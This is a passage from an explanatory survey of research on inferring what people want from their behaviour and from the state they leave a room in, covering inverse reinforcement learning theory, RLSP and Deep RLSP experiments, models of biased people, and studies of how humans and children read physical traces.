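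The Boltzmann result for the best policies still holds as long as, in every situation, Alice takes the action that serves her best more often than any other. Her mistakes do not have to follow the exponential formula, so she can be clumsy in the kitchen and careful everywhere else.

The theorem's guarantee holds only if the person's most frequent action is also her best one, and a systematic bias can easily break this condition. Someone who plans to clear her garage every weekend but always puts it off is most often doing what is worse by her own plans. An observer with a Boltzmann model will conclude that she prefers to leave the garage as it is.

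This positive result does not apply directly to RLSP. The careless Alice with ten rooms meets the theorem's condition, since she avoids the vase on 57% of her trips, yet the robot was almost certain that she didn't care about it. The theorem does not rule out this error because Skalse and Abate require that some reward function could produce the observed behaviour under the assumed model. The robot considered only the weights 0 and 3, and under its model neither would lead a person to break vases at the rate she does.

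RLSP also has to get the scale of the inferred reward right, not just the ranking, because it weighs that reward against the specified one. Skalse and Abate count two reward functions as equivalent if one is a multiple of the other, but that difference in scale can change what a robot does. If a robot told to hurry infers a penalty of 0.3 for breaking the vase when the true penalty is 3, it will break the vase to save 1 unit of time.

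### Small errors about time and about the world

An IRL algorithm must also be given the dynamics and the person's *discount rate*, which specifies how much less she values a reward for each step she has to wait. At a rate of 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of its value. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that for all three standard models, any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one. They presumed at the time that a small error would still give a *similar* reward.

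The next year they tested this presumption and found no such guarantee. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), proves that if the assumed discount rate or dynamics are even slightly wrong, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5, which they describe as very large. If we picture the two rewards as arrows, an error of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees between them, and 90 degrees would mean they were unrelated.

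A tiny error about a person's discount rate can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose Alice's discount rate is 0.99 and she has no feelings about a hall she only passes through. An observer who believes her rate is 0.98 can include a term in its estimate of her reward that adds 980 when she enters the hall and subtracts 1,000 when she leaves one step later. At a rate of 0.98, the later loss is worth 980 when she enters, so the two amounts cancel and the estimate still fits her behaviour perfectly. At her actual rate, the loss is worth 990, so passing through the hall lowers her estimated total reward by 10. The observer could make both amounts a thousand times larger and the estimate would fit just as well, but the hall would then seem to matter more to her than everything she actually cares about.

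The theorem therefore describes the worst case, in which enormous rewards cancel out. Skalse and Abate noted in 2023 that their negative results may not hold if the observer considers only a limited class of reward functions. RLSP limits the class in two ways. Its reward depends on a short list of features of the state, so it cannot reward entering and leaving a hall separately unless somebody writes a feature for them, and its prior makes very large weights improbable. In this setting, the theorem gives no reason to expect a disaster from a slightly wrong discount rate.

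A version of the vase calculation illustrates how much a small error in the dynamics might matter to such a restricted observer. Suppose a housekeeper has a 5% chance of replacing a broken vase before each new trip, and the robot doesn't know this. It will calculate a likelihood ratio of 25 instead of the correct 11. This greatly overstates the strength of the evidence, but it raises the robot's confidence only from 92% to 96%, which is unlikely to change what it does.

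Skalse and Abate also show that a small difference in observed behaviour can correspond to a large difference in the reward. This matters because any finite sample gives a slightly inaccurate picture of a person's policy. Their proof relies on people who hardly care. An Alice who puts a weight of 0.001 on keeping the vase whole behaves almost exactly like one who puts the same weight on breaking it, although the two want opposite things. Skalse and Abate suggest that such reward functions are unlikely to come up. A mistake about someone who hardly cares also does her little harm. But a person's behaviour can also depend this little on what she wants because she is extremely careless, and a mistake about her preferences could matter a great deal to her.

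### People who are learning, people who fall short, and people who know more

Three 2026 papers replace the standard models with weaker or more realistic assumptions about people. Each proves a useful result, but only by adding an assumption of its own.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers somebody who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. One can model her as a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. In the basic case, an observer can then learn her best option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. The observer's total loss from these guesses is at most 1 unit more than the upper limit on her own total loss.

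But the observer cannot, in general, learn how much she values everything else. Once she has settled on thrillers, she has no reason to show whether she prefers comedies to westerns. If she instead gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational, her errors help the observer, because she keeps choosing the other genres at rates that reflect how much she likes them. The paper proves that an observer who knows her level of rationality can use how often she chooses each genre to estimate how much she values it, up to a constant. It leaves some related guarantees for this kind of learner as conjectures.

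These guarantees depend on watching a long series of choices, in which early mistakes matter less and less. But the effect of an early mistake on a room can be permanent. If Alice is indifferent to the vase during the first two of her five trips, and then discovers that she likes it, the vase survives only 22% of the time. The robot will usually find it broken, even though she would now take care to protect it.

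*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces a model of how people err with an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible reward. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the observer keeps those consistent with everyone's behaviour. The paper proves that this method can identify the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if nobody in the data comes close to following it, provided that people's behaviour covers enough of the alternatives. Standard methods have no such guarantee, and in some cases their error stays fixed on data that would let this method make its error arbitrarily small.

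The careless Alice shows how much the observer's conclusions depend on the limit. She takes the route that breaks the vase on 43% of her trips, losing 3 units each time, for an average loss of about 1.28 units per trip. If the observer is told that she loses at most 0.3, it will conclude that her weight on the vase is no more than 0.7, which rules out her true weight. A limit of 1.3 is correct, but it allows any weight from about −2.3 to 3.1, which includes indifference and a strong wish to see the vase broken. The observer needs other people's behaviour to narrow this range. Kim and colleagues state that their guarantees assume the limits are true, and the limits do not come from the behaviour itself.

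People may also look irrational because they know something the observer doesn't. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors always choose correctly, but nobody recorded the patients' blood pressure. An ordinary IRL algorithm would infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

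Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest amount of hidden information that would make the recorded decisions look close to optimal. Their algorithm first fits a single reward function to all the decisions, then adds the smallest adjustments for individual patients needed to explain the rest. The method cannot recover what the doctors knew, and it measures the missing information only if the doctors are good at their job. Someone who trusted the records more than the doctors could read the same data as evidence of bad medicine. Similarly, if Alice keeps an ugly vase in the best spot in the room, she may have poor judgement, or she may know that her mother is coming to visit.

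Even if an agent is perfectly rational, an observer may not be able to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study AI agents that choose optimally according to their own model of the world and correctly predict the effects of their actions in a familiar environment. They construct a medical agent whose observed behaviour fits two different models of how blood pressure affects a disease. If patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant, the agent's choice of treatment depends on which model it has. An observer can sometimes rule out certain choices in a new environment, but in this case cannot rule out either treatment. The problem is at least as hard with people, who may be wrong about the effects of their actions even in a familiar environment.

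### Supplying the missing assumptions

Despite these results, people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. An algorithm with the same assumptions could rule out the possibility that Alice hates everything she does, as any visitor to her house would.

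Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate together. With 10 states and 2 actions, a policy consists of 10 independent numbers, but by their count the rewards, beliefs and discount rate behind it involve 211. For decades, economists have made up the difference with assumptions. They might suppose that people's beliefs about the world are accurate, that the discount rate is known, or that the reward for one particular action in each state is known.

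This can work very well when the outside knowledge is good. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form the players' beliefs could take, they could infer how the players believed serve direction affected their chances of winning.

If an economist is wrong about the reward for the reference action, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards, so the data may not reveal the mistake. The model may then make wrong predictions about what people would do if circumstances changed. In an extreme example from Rawat and Rust, a reward function that assigns each action the logarithm of how often the person takes it will always fit perfectly. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's Alice who wants to do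 exactly what she does.

So the reply succeeds, but it implies that the state of a room is evidence of preferences only when combined with a theory of how the person acts and errs. Two robots with different theories can look at the same room and reach opposite conclusions. If both theories fit the person's behaviour equally well, looking at more rooms of the same kind will not settle which is right. A robot also should not be more confident about the preference than its theory allows. A 30% chance that Alice was acting from habit kept the robot's confidence below 77%, however long the vase survived.

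Some of the necessary assumptions are much safer than others. There is very little risk in assuming that Alice does not systematically pursue the opposite of what she wants. Reasonable observers could disagree about how careless she is, how far ahead she looks and whether she noticed the vase, and the answers affect the inference. Observers can investigate some of these questions by watching her do a task whose goal they already know, as with the tennis players, and counting her mistakes. To apply the result to her living room, they must assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes there.

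## Tests with simulated people

The worst-case proofs don't show how well the inference works in an ordinary room. Testing that requires comparing the inferred reward with what the person wanted, which researchers rarely know for real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter who infers people's rewards from their behaviour or reports has to assume something about their biases, and that the experiment will not reveal if the assumption is wrong. Most tests therefore use simulated people, whose reward functions the researchers wrote.

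### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, simple environments in which Alice and the robot move from square to square. Each gridworld has a true reward, which covers everything Alice wants, and a specified reward, which usually leaves part of it out. The robot sees the state in which Alice left the world, infers a reward from it, and combines this with its instructions:

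final reward = inferred reward + λ × specified reward

The number λ sets how much the specified reward counts relative to the evidence from the room. Without the specified reward, the robot would usually do nothing, because the inferred reward favours the state it is already in. Building the specified reward into the prior instead worked about equally well. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the achievable true reward the robot collected.

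They compared RLSP with three simpler robots. One followed only the specified reward. Another was also penalised whenever the features of the world differed from those it first observed. The last used *relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It penalises a robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs this penalty because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

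In Alice's room, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked round the vase. Both penalties also protected the vase. But RLSP gave carpets a small positive weight, although Alice was indifferent to them. This happened because the robot was given her exact starting position, and most of the few routes that fitted both her start and her finish crossed a carpet.

The next world adds a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if anyone steps on it. The robot penalized for departing from the observed features broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, which changes regardless of what Alice wants, and a negative weight to broken trains. Relative reachability also kept the train safe, because nobody can repair a broken train.

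In the apple world, the robot has no instructions. There are three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. Only RLSP led the robot to pick more. RLSP also wrongly inferred that Alice dislikes apples on trees and enjoys carrying them, but these errors did no harm because they too encouraged harvesting.

The battery world tests whether a robot can tell that some side effects are welcome. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and Alice has already used one of her two spares. In the hard version, the robot's instructions mention only the purple door. Both penalties treat using the last battery as damage, so the robots using them let the train stop. The RLSP robot kept it running. But because putting a battery in the train uses it up, the evidence could not separate wanting the train to run from wanting fewer batteries. RLSP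 inferred both, so the robot might have thrown the battery away if the room had contained a bin.

In the last world, the vase stands far from Alice's route but on the robot's. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot broke the vase.

| World | Specified reward alone | Penalty for departures | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
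| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, full instructions | Passes | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes |
| Batteries, door only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails if Alice's start is known |

RLSP correctly inferred nothing about Alice's wishes from the far-away vase. But it produces a single weight for each feature, and a weight of zero can mean either that Alice does not mind broken vases or that the room contains no evidence about them. A robot that maximises reward treats the two cases alike and takes the shortest path, even if that breaks the vase. The penalty methods protected the vase because they penalise any change, regardless of Alice's history, which is also why they failed with the apples and the batteries.

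### When the robot does not know Alice's history

The far-away vase survived when Shah and colleagues did not tell RLSP where Alice had started and had it treat every starting state as equally likely. In some of the possible pasts, she started at the purple door, and her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the vase. She must have walked around it in those pasts, so RLSP inferred that she minded breaking it.

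A version of the earlier vase calculation shows how weak such evidence can be. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice's five trips took her past the vase and an 80% chance that she never went near it. An intact vase is then only 1.2 times as likely if she cares about it as if she doesn't, so seeing one raises the robot's confidence that she cares from 50% to 54%. This can be enough to make the robot go around the vase if the detour is short.

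The robot did the right thing here, but for a mistaken reason. Alice had started in the bottom left corner and never had to avoid the vase, but the robot inferred that she had taken care not to break it. Its guess that she cared about the vase happened to be correct. None of the five worlds contained a breakable object that Alice was indifferent to, so the tests could not penalise a method for protecting such objects needlessly.

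Elsewhere, uncertainty about the starting state made RLSP's inferences more cautious. In the original room, it inferred a weaker dislike of broken vases, because Alice had no chance to break one in many possible pasts. It also inferred a weaker liking for apples in the basket, because some might have been there already. It no longer wrongly inferred that Alice liked carpets. The robot still passed every test, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the assumptions about where Alice started need no special care, at least in worlds like these.

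They also gave RLSP the wrong value for how long Alice had been acting. When the assumed time was too short, the robot learned little, since one or two actions could serve many goals. When it was too long, the robot still learned what to leave alone but got worse at inferring tasks. For example, picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that Alice hardly wants apples. In the battery world, the only past that fitted an assumed 100 steps had Alice waiting until the 98th step to put the battery in, which makes little sense under any reward function.

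These results agree with Shah's conclusion that a final state is most useful for learning what should not change. Even when its estimate of the time was badly wrong, the robot did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone. But overestimating the time also makes the evidence about vases look stronger than it is, because the robot counts trips Alice never made. The mistake looked harmless in these tests because Alice did care about her vases. Shah and colleagues add that people make long plans with many stages, and that a robot that sees only part of one might infer bad rewards.

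### Simulating the past backwards

A robot with moving joints has infinitely many states, so Deep RLSP samples a few hundred possible pasts instead of considering every one. It samples them by working backwards from the observed state.

The algorithm builds up a possible past one step at a time by alternating between two learned models. An *inverse policy* estimates which action the person has just taken, given the state it led to. An *inverse dynamics model* then estimates the state before that action.

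To train the inverse policy, the algorithm finds a policy that pursues its current guess of the reward and runs that policy forwards in a simulator. It records which action led to which state, so it can learn to predict the action from the resulting state. It then adjusts the reward, as before, to bring the backward and forward simulations closer together.

The algorithm starts with pasts one step long and gradually lengthens them to ten. Lindner and colleagues tried going back 30 steps, but small errors in each backward step added up and the results got worse. Ten steps is a very short history for a simulated body, and a living room would need a longer one.

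They tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies: a pole that must be kept upright, a running "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and took snapshots of it in action. They gave Deep RLSP the snapshots but not the true reward. They then trained a new policy on the reward it inferred and scored that policy on the true reward.

They also tried a much simpler method, *AverageFeatures*, which ignores the past and rewards the robot for being in states whose features resemble those of the snapshot. The scores below are for a single snapshot, averaged over three runs, with the standard error after the ± sign.

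| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 1,000 | 303 ± 299 | 6 ± 2 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 ± 2,073 | 6,466 ± 3,343 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 ± 2,733 | 12,443 ± 645 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 ± 634 | 2,537 ± 363 |

AverageFeatures came close to the expert at running backwards, scoring more than twice as high as Deep RLSP. It still led when given more snapshots, scoring 12,829 to Deep RLSP's 7,917 with ten. In forward running with ten snapshots, Deep RLSP scored slightly higher, 6,917 to 6,245, but the difference was well within the error. Both methods scored below 100 on the hopper when a fall ended the attempt, because the hoppers they trained hopped but soon fell over.

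In the running tasks, most of the useful information was in the snapshot itself, which includes the speed of each joint as well as its position. A cheetah that keeps its body in a state like that of a running cheetah will be running, so there is no need to work out how it got there. Lindner and colleagues also conclude that a single state specifies running very well. Deep RLSP's success at running is therefore weak evidence that reconstructing the past works.

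The pole task is better evidence because AverageFeatures failed completely, but the evidence is limited. There were only three runs, and the standard error was almost as large as the average, which means that one run scored nearly all the points and the other two almost none. Lindner and colleagues also had to add recordings of an expert to the training data, because a pole pushed at random falls before the model can learn what balancing looks like. An imitation method called GAIL, which also received the expert's action and the state that followed, scored a perfect 1,000 on the pole task but did badly at running.

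The strongest evidence for simulating the past comes from a trick in which the cheetah balances on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned this fairly well from one snapshot, though the cheetah sometimes fell on its back, while AverageFeatures produced nothing similar. Getting a reasonable match for a jumping trick took 50 snapshots, perhaps because one snapshot of a cheetah in mid-air doesn't show most of the jump. Lindner and colleagues judged both tricks by watching videos, after an attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive.

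They also found that the inferred rewards for these tricks worked only when a policy was trained on them briefly. With longer training, the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The reward was a good enough guide close to the behaviour it was inferred from, but optimising it further led to other behaviour that also scored well.

An example from Lindner and colleagues suggests why history should matter more in a house than on a running track. A visitor who comes across an elaborate house of cards knows not to knock it down, even if they have never seen one before, because somebody must have taken a lot of trouble to build it. A method that only tries to keep things as they are has no reason to protect the cards more than a newspaper somebody dropped beside them.

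### How much the features and the tuning contributed

In the gridworlds, Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had, while AverageFeatures failed several tests. It broke the vase in Alice's room because it gave zero weight to the feature that counted broken vases. There were no broken vases, so the feature's value was zero, and AverageFeatures set the weight to match. Lindner and colleagues note that the method would probably have passed this test if the programmers had counted whole vases instead.

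For the moving bodies, Deep RLSP learned its features with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it, which may not preserve what people care about. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) simulated a person who gets angry when a robot takes too many apples, then trained classifiers on 50 labelled examples to tell whether the person was satisfied in a given state. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier scored 0.80 from a raw image of the state and only 0.60 from an autoencoder's features. It scored 0.93 from the internal activity of a robot that had learned to anticipate the anger because it lost apples when the person was angry. When the anger did not affect the robot's apples, the score fell to 0.79. The state contained evidence of what the person wanted, but the best features for finding it came from a robot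 trained where the person's anger affected how many apples it kept.

The gridworld results also depended on tuning. Shah and colleagues chose λ separately for each method. Lindner and colleagues put the adjustable weight on the inferred reward instead, and raised it from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. They knew some change was needed because they had deliberately written specified rewards that led to bad behaviour. Someone giving instructions to a household robot, by contrast, would not know whether she had forgotten anything.

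A more basic limit of all these tests is that the simulated person satisfied the optimisation assumption by construction. The gridworlds were in states that somebody pursuing the true reward would plausibly leave behind, and the snapshots came from experts trained on the true reward. The tests therefore measure how well the algorithms recover preferences when the assumption holds. Lindner and colleagues give a simple case in which it fails. Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess reveals little about how clean he would like it.

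### A diner who gives in to temptation

Several simulations do break the assumption, but they infer preferences from a person's actions, which reveal more than the state left behind.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* simulates people who walk through a small town to find lunch and discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value, or less for more impatient people. Suppose a diner values donuts at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 16. When she sets out, the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe is five, so the donuts are worth 10/4 = 2.5 to her and the meal is worth 16/6 = 2.7, and she heads for the cafe. But her route passes the donut shop. At its door, the donuts are worth 10 and the meal, now two steps away, is worth 16/3 = 5.3, so she goes in.

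A *naive* diner does not foresee this, while a *sophisticated* one does and takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop. An observer who allows for both types can therefore learn from the route. In one test, the same diner ate donuts on two days and took the longer route to the cafe on another. The algorithm put a probability of 0.59 on her preferring the cafe, although she had chosen it less often. A model that allowed only for random error inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as a mistake.

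The margin is small, and the 50 human judges who saw the same three trips were no more certain. 54% of them (±7 percentage points) thought she preferred the cafe, so they may have been evenly split.

The inference would be harder still for a robot that sees only results, because the main clue was the detour, and where she ends up doesn't show that she took it. A robot that found two donut receipts and one from the cafe would have good reason to conclude that she likes donuts better.

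### When irrational people are easier to read

A bias can also make a person's preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues start from the standard equation for planning ahead and represent each bias by altering one part at a time. Lowering the discount rate makes the person short-sighted, and raising the probability of good outcomes makes her optimistic. They simulated eight kinds of irrational person in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and had 64 possible reward functions to choose from.

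When the observer knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at the right strength, revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. The observer could infer the reward most easily from the behavior of optimists.

A driving simulation shows why short-sighted people can reveal more about their preferences than far-sighted people. A far-sighted driver merges into traffic much the same way whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed will swerve off the road to overtake, while one who cares less will merge normally. With four possible preferences, the probability the observer assigned to the true one was typically 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, no better than guessing, and 50% after watching the most short-sighted driver.

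The same is true of Alice's vase. If the route that breaks it is a detour that leaves her 3 units worse off, a perfectly rational Alice would never take it, whether or not she cared about the vase, so we would learn nothing about her preferences from finding it intact. The Boltzmann Alice sometimes takes the detour by mistake, which is why an intact vase gave a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The everyday argument that she would have broken the vase by accident if she didn't care about it also depends on her sometimes making mistakes.

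All this holds only if the observer knows how the person errs. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every irrational person as Boltzmann-rational, the inferences could be worse than those made with no evidence. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she plans too few steps ahead to consider a larger one. The Boltzmann observer concludes that she does not value the larger reward much. Using the wrong model worsened the inferences by far more than any difference between one bias and another.

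An observer given the kind of bias but not its strength often still did much better than one that made the Boltzmann assumption. Even modeling short-sightedness with the wrong formula was better than ignoring it.

### Learning the biases from data

If the observer does not know a person's biases, it could try to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network to model how a person plans, including their biases. They simulated 12 kinds of person: an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. The network received 8,000 demonstrations in random gridworlds of 14 by 14 squares. They then measured how much of the possible reward a robot would earn by pursuing the reward the network had inferred.

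| How the observer models the person | Reward earned, average over all 12 |
|---|---|
| Assumes she is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes she is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learns her biases from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns her biases, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns her biases with no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model, but only with some outside help. Without that help, the observer did little better than with a random reward, as expected from the impossibility theorems.

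A method could predict a person's actions well and still infer very little about what she wanted. For the optimal person, the network with no starting point correctly predicted 72% of her actions in new gridworlds, more than any other method, but acting on the reward it inferred earned only 2.6% of the reward possible.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues thought that the benefit of learning biases was small compared with the loss from using a neural network as the planner. An exact planning algorithm that did not learn biases earned 98% for the optimal person, against about 87% for the networks that learned. It also earned at least 87% for each of the five biased people without noise. But it did badly with some of the noisy ones, earning less than 9% for two of them, and averaged 71.9% over all 12. Their conclusion holds for people who are biased but consistent, but not for the full range they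 simulated.

The researchers suggest that ignoring the biases did so little harm with consistent people because the robot only needed to find the most rewarding square, and a biased person who eventually gets there reveals where it is. This would help inference from states, since an odd route does not matter to an observer who sees only the destination. It does not help when the bias changes the destination, as it did for the diner who ended up with donuts.

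### How accurate the model has to be

Chan and colleagues showed that a badly wrong model of a person can ruin the inference, which raises the question of how much a slightly wrong one costs. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that a tiny error can in principle lead to a very large mistake about the reward. But their proof gives the person a quirk at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. Under a milder condition, they prove that the error stays in proportion:

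expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between real and assumed behaviour

Roughly, the condition is that a person who already prefers an option never switches away from it when it becomes more rewarding. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. For someone as careless as the Alice who broke most of her vases, c is small and the guarantee is weak.

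Their simulations were consistent with this result. In one gridworld, a person can stop at a nearby reward of 1 or go past lava to a larger reward, whose size the observer has to estimate. She has a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction at each step. If she underestimates this risk, she heads for the distant reward too often, and if she is short-sighted, she settles for the near one too often. In both cases, the observer's error grew gradually as her bias got stronger.

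Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for experts would misjudge where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players. As they shifted the observer's model step by step from an expert towards this imitation, the estimate of the pad's position improved.

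This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The observer had to estimate only one number, the size of a reward or the position of a pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed that enough data would determine it uniquely. The disasters that Skalse and Abate describe come from large rewards that cancel each other out, which can't happen when the observer estimates only one number. A household robot would have to estimate many weights at once, often from evidence that doesn't distinguish between them.

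### Wrong ideas about what the person could have done

An observer can understand a person's biases and still misjudge which options she has. To simulate such mistakes, Freedman and colleagues used four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares. They sorted the errors into five classes and ran 24 random trials of each. The median loss of reward was zero in every class.

In one class, however, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, while no other class averaged more than 0.23. The large losses arose when the robot thought the person had a good option that she lacked, and also overlooked some of the poor options she had. Her choice could then look like the worst one available, and the robot concluded that she wanted the opposite of what she wanted.

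The tenant with the cracked window could suffer from this error. Suppose she can't afford a repair, so she can only leave the window cracked or board it up. Score a boarded window 0, a cracked one 1 and a whole one 2, and suppose the robot is unsure whether she wants a high score or a low one. She leaves the window cracked, and the robot applies the Boltzmann formula to the options it thinks she had:

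| Options the robot assumes | Confidence that she wants a better window |
|---|---|
| Boarded or cracked (correct) | 73% |
| Boarded, cracked or whole | 50% |
| Cracked or whole | 27% |

If the robot has the correct list of options, it infers that she chose the better of two poor windows. If it wrongly adds a repair to the list, the evidence cancels out. If it also leaves out the option of boarding up the window, it infers that she probably likes the crack.

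Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should therefore err on the side of assuming too many options. In the tenant's case, this would leave the robot undecided instead of wrong. But the advice would backfire with the vase in the back room that Alice never enters, because the robot would count breaking it as one of her options.

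## Tests with real people: traces left behind and objects put away

The last set of tests used simulated people who followed rules written by researchers, but real people have their own reasons for leaving a room the way they do. Psychologists have studied what observers infer about an absent person from the traces she left, and roboticists have studied whether a program can learn where a person likes things kept from how she has arranged them.

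### A pile of cookie crumbs

Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people floor plans of 23 small rooms. Each room was a 7-by-7 grid with up to three doors, sometimes a few walls, three corners that someone might want to reach, and a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. Participants used sliders to rate how likely it was that the person who dropped the crumbs had been heading for each corner. If the room had more than one door, they also rated how likely the person was to have entered through each one.

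The researchers compared these ratings with a model that works much like RLSP. It simulates the routes a person might take from each door to each corner and adds up the probabilities of those that pass through the crumbs. It assumes that she makes very few detours and is equally likely to drop the crumbs at any step, so if her route has n steps, the chance that they fall on any given square along it is 1/n.

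Suppose there is one door, and the shortest routes to corners A and C both pass through the crumbs. The route to A has 6 steps and the route to C has 10. No sensible route to B passes through the crumbs. The model gives A a probability of (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/10) = 62.5%, C 37.5% and B zero. If a second, equally short route to A avoided the crumbs, a person heading for A would have passed them only half the time, and the probability of A would fall to 45%.

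The model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. A statistical formula that used only the number of doors and the distances between crumbs, corners and doors reached 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to the participants' answers. So people were doing more than picking the nearest corner.

Another 40 people drew the route they thought the person had taken. Their routes were less efficient than the model predicted, but the doors and corners they chose agreed closely with the first group's ratings (a correlation of 0.89). In a third experiment, 40 people saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's, but with only 15 pictures the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.91. People's judgements differed most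 from the model's when the evidence only slightly favoured one answer.

### When the person has not finished

RLSP treats the observed state as the end of Alice's activity, but a robot may well arrive while she is in the middle of something. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models an observer who sees one snapshot, taken at any point in a person's activity. In one task, someone is spelling a word with six letter blocks when a fire alarm forces her to leave. Participants looked at the blocks and judged which ones she had touched. The researchers recruited 200 people for each experiment. The model's answers correlated strongly with people's judgments in this task and in two others, finding gems in a grid and using keys to open doors.

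Blocks that spell half a word are evidence of what someone wants, even though she doesn't want them left that way. A robot that took the arrangement as finished might stop her from completing the word when she came back. An observer who allows for an interruption can instead infer which word she was trying to spell.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated routes from each door and threw away those that missed the crumbs, which took more than 300,000 simulated routes per goal. Chandra and colleagues instead start from the observed state and extend the route in both directions, so every simulated route fits the evidence. At each backward step, a weighted coin toss determines whether to stop, and the calculation corrects for this. Unlike RLSP, their method therefore doesn't require anyone to specify how long the person has been acting.

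Ten simulated routes per goal gave a good estimate in the simplest room. But in the block task, an estimate from ten samples differed by 0.36 from an estimate based on 1,000, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

Chandra and colleagues also ran the model on an example that they did not test with human judges. A hungry student can see a Korean food truck from home, but a wall hides a second parking spot, where a Lebanese truck is parked. The snapshot shows her beside the wall, walking back towards the Korean truck. The model infers that she went to look behind the wall hoping for Mexican food, which neither truck sells, and is now settling for Korean. An observer who considered only the two available trucks would conclude that Korean food was her favourite.

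### Open drawers and missing rice

Even young children can make inferences of this kind. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020) showed 35 children aged four to six pairs of pictures of a dresser with some of its drawers open. The children had to match a picture to what the person at the dresser had known or been doing. She might have known exactly where an object was, had no idea, or remembered partway through the search, or she might have been playing rather than searching. The children could do this, which means that they could use the state of a room as evidence of what somebody knew as well as what she wanted.

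The absence of a trace can also be evidence. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that when children interpret a missing trace, they consider how hard it would have been to hide. Lifting an upside-down cup full of rice usually leaves grains on the table, while lifting one with a few large rocks in it may leave nothing. A clean table is therefore good evidence that nobody lifted the cup of rice, but only weak evidence about the cup of rocks. Alice's carpets are like the rocks, because walking on them leaves no mark.

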